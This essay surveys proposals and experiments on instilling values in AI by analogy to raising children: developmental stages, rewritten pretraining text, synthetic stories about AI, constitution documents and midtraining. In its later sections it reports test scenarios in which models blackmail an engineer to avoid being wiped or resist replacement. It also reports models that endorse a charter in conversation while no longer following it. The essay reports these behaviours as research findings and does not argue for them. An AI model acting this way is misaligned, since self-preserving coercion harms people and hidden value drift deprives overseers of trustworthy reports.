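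Technically, data is incompressible if no program shorter than the data can produce it. That is too strong a claim about common sense, because everyday experience is repetitive, and language models learn much of common sense from other people's writing in far less than twenty years. Ana's claim is more plausible for judgement about particular people, such as knowing whether a friend wants advice or only company. Jax could be copied, as Sutton would copy his own machine, but the first upbringing would still take just as long.

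The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed that an AI should pass through stages of ethical development, like those psychologists have described in people. The best-known stages are Lawrence Kohlberg's. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) summarises them as three pairs:

- In stages 1 and 2, people avoid punishment and pursue their own interests.
- In stages 3 and 4, they meet social expectations and follow rules.
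- In stages 5 and 6, they reason from abstract principles and universal ethics.

Most people reason at stage 4, and few reach stage 6.

Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, add that an ethical intelligence should follow a logically coherent set of principles and find examples of them in its own experience. On this view, a teacher who lies to the machine undermines the lesson about honesty. But Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI.

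*Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a similar proposal for today's developers. An AI would learn values suited to its abilities at each stage, much as a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. According to the paper, these values could still fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

A developer who followed these stages would need to know when a model was ready for the next one. The model's explanations of its own choices might not help, because they might sound morally mature from the start. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* argues that training gives language models the vocabulary of Kohlberg's late stages without the substance.

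*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) reports the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that the intelligence people use in caregiving matters for how we train AI. The writer Brian Christian describes how developers moved from coding behaviour by hand to designing rewards, then to having AI learn from demonstrations, and then from human preferences. He thinks this is coming to resemble raising a child, because the aim is an agent that can act on its own in a changing world. He also expects the roles to reverse one day, when AI becomes more capable than we are and looks after us. A bad AI carer could then spoil people into passivity.

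Upbringing lacks a score for success, and supplying one is harder because a parent usually wants a child to develop purposes of its own. A child who grows up to disagree with its parents may be a success, but a preference model that rewards agreement would not score it as one.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which an AI earns more freedom as it shows that it can use freedom well. Early mistakes would then happen while the system is too weak to do much damage. The paper describes a first laboratory trial with a multi-agent AI called Cade. The trial shows that developers can try the approach, but not that it works better than ordinary training.

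### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks these hopes overlook what a child brings to its upbringing. His 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* begins with a television story about aliens whose ships can pass through asteroids. The heroes capture one of these ships, and their captain takes a lever from it for his own ship, as if the lever would work without the machinery behind it.

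Treating children kindly helps to make them kind because evolution gave them machinery that responds to kindness in that way. If a program lacks that machinery, kind treatment may not have the same effect. Yudkowsky accepts that a grown AI would depend on its environment, but only in the ways its program determined.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, tries to identify this machinery. He argues that most of the brain learns from experience, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. Some of these drives are social, such as feeling bad when a friend suffers or wanting the approval of people we admire. A learner without social drives could grow up in a loving family and learn only how to get what it wants from its relatives. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the human social drives operate so they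 can build something similar into an AI's reward.

Both writers hold that innate structure is missing and that better schooling would not supply it. Sutton's warning against building things in applies less clearly here, because a drive such as sympathy helps determine what the learner is trying to achieve, whereas a rule about hidden objects describes the world. An automated search could look for good drives, as evolution did, but someone would first have to define "good".

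Yudkowsky made his argument before language models, which complicate it. These models learn from text written by people with evolved social drives, so they learn how kind and cruel characters behave and what makes them change. This knowledge isn't a social drive, but training text can act on it, and researchers can measure how much effect the text has.

### Model raising

The most detailed plan for bringing up a language model comes from Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They object that developers first build a model's abilities and add values afterwards, which they compare to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite the pretraining text in several ways:

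- The text would take the perspective of a single "I". *Moby Dick* would begin with something like "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*."
- Facts would arrive as experiences. A kind grandfather might explain forestry and teach care for the land at the same time.
- The "I" would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- Lessons would go from simple to complex. For honesty, the model would start with definitions, move on to historical cases of corruption and finish with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
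- All of this would express chosen values from the first token.

An existing language model would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues expect the new model to hold its values more firmly than its teacher, because it would learn them together with everything else. They present no experiments. They claim both that values should be taught early and that lessons should follow a child-like order, but the evidence so far mostly concerns the first claim.

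### Pretraining on stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AI systems described in their training text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, such as whether to deceive their developers. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options and recorded how often it chose the harmful one.

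| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios related to the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the better option before anyone taught it to prefer that option.

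All the models then received the same further training on conversations and human-style preferences. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model initially trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model initially trained on bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, which a simple analogy to bad influences in childhood would not predict.

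The result on timing is the most relevant to Aydin's plan. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so this experiment gives little reason to start at the first token. Models given the good examples also scored two to four percentage points lower on general benchmarks, whatever the timing.

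OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, the model trained on about 340 million tokens of these documents, then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects. This later stage included no safety training.

On Tice's own scenarios, the model trained on documents about good AI still did best. On a wider set of chat tests, documents about good AI and documents about bad AI had similar effects on most measures, and both often improved the model's behavior compared with using no documents. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the documents made no overall difference. OpenAI suggests the documents may work by making alignment more prominent as a subject for the model, which stories about bad AI also do.

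The gain shrank as the tests became less similar to the training documents. OpenAI changed the model, the timing and the later training all at once, so this test can't isolate the effect of scale. Still, it is a reason not to expect a result from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to carry over to a leading model.

### Teaching a written character

Anthropic has had better results with documents about its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues studied scenarios in which an AI agent could do something seriously wrong to protect itself or reach its goal. In one, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer who plans to wipe the agent is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them was about this kind of situation. The experiments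 used models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku lines, and the post gives no parameter counts.

Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues admit that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have done the same.

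In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in 22% of test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI avoided similar wrongdoing lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person with an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. The most important step in making them was having Claude revise each answer to fit the constitution better, which lowered the misconduct rate from 19% to about 1%. Here a written standard and a model able to apply it did provide a useful partial score.

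The effect of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. Models trained on them still behaved better than a comparison model and kept improving. This later training rewarded harmless behaviour, though, so it reinforced what the models had already learned. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to safety, which may be one reason the results differ.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents a model is trained on first can change what it learns from the same later training. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed it to pro-American values. They then trained both models identically to prefer those cheeses. Afterwards,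 the first model also preferred affordable art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political opinions.

Researchers trained models with 32 billion parameters first on a document about good conduct, which included how to accept being replaced, and then on example conversations. The harmful choices occurred in scenarios much like Anthropic's.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
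|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many example conversations to match these results if it hadn't read the documents. But on Qwen3, conversations with written-out reasoning caught up when there were enough of them. Both methods had nearly eliminated harmful choices by then, so the test couldn't show whether the documents still gave an advantage.

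### How easily later training overrides early lessons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that early lessons can be fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships to routes, either by following a charter with rules about fairness or by choosing the cheapest ship. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

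The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest ship. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change. Smaller models were similarly sensitive, and varying the amount of early reading affected the results less than varying the later examples.

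Reading the charter early also transferred only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed such rules 53% of the time after reading the charter and 19% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed these rules in action with general descriptions.

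The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In another model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in an artificial setting, and they point out that leading companies may have better methods.

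These experiments are reasonably consistent with each other. Early lessons influence a model when later training supports them or leaves the choice open, but that influence can disappear quickly when later training contradicts them. This resembles how some language models forgot their first language once training on it stopped. A child's early values are presumably harder to erase with 164 examples, so a developer who wants a model's values to be as firm will need to do more than teach them early.

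### A sheltered start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closest to testing a child-like order. They note that people often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until they added harmful material, rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. They added these at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

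With the usual way of generating text, models sheltered for the first 20% or 60% of training were generally the safest. The model sheltered throughout was the least safe before further training. After an extra round of mathematics training, which can weaken a model's safety, the 20% sheltered period worked best. Average scores on general benchmarks varied by less than two points.

However, the best timing changed when the researchers used a method that steers the model away from text it expects to be harmful. The method relied on a warning tag in the training data, and on most tests it worked best when the model had seen the tag from the beginning. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, but Sam and colleagues note that more material didn't consistently make a model safer. Timing therefore probably mattered as well, though they tested only one size of model.

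The models' training introduced danger after a sheltered start, which a parent might recognise. But it did not move from simple moral ideas to harder ones, and nobody adjusted it to what the models had already learned.

### What a test of moral stages would need

Nobody seems to have tested in a controlled experiment whether child-like stages help a model form values. The studies of AI stories and written characters vary what a model reads or when it reads it, but none compares a child-like moral curriculum with the same material in another order. The effect of early data is a separate question, since the stages could be useless even if early data matters, and they could help even if the whole sequence came late in training.

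Aydin's lessons on honesty would make a good test. One group of models would read the definitions, then the historical cases, then the dilemmas. A second group would read the same documents in random order, and a third in reverse. The reversed group is necessary because models tend to remember recent material best, so the first group might do well only because it finished with the dilemmas. All the models would then get the same further training, including some examples that reward dishonesty, before facing new situations as agents.

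The test would be affordable at a small scale. Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Three groups of three such models would take about 180,000 hours and cost about $360,000, assuming $2 an hour. Repeating the test on larger models would cost much more, but it would be needed to check whether any benefit from the stages is another head start that disappears with scale.
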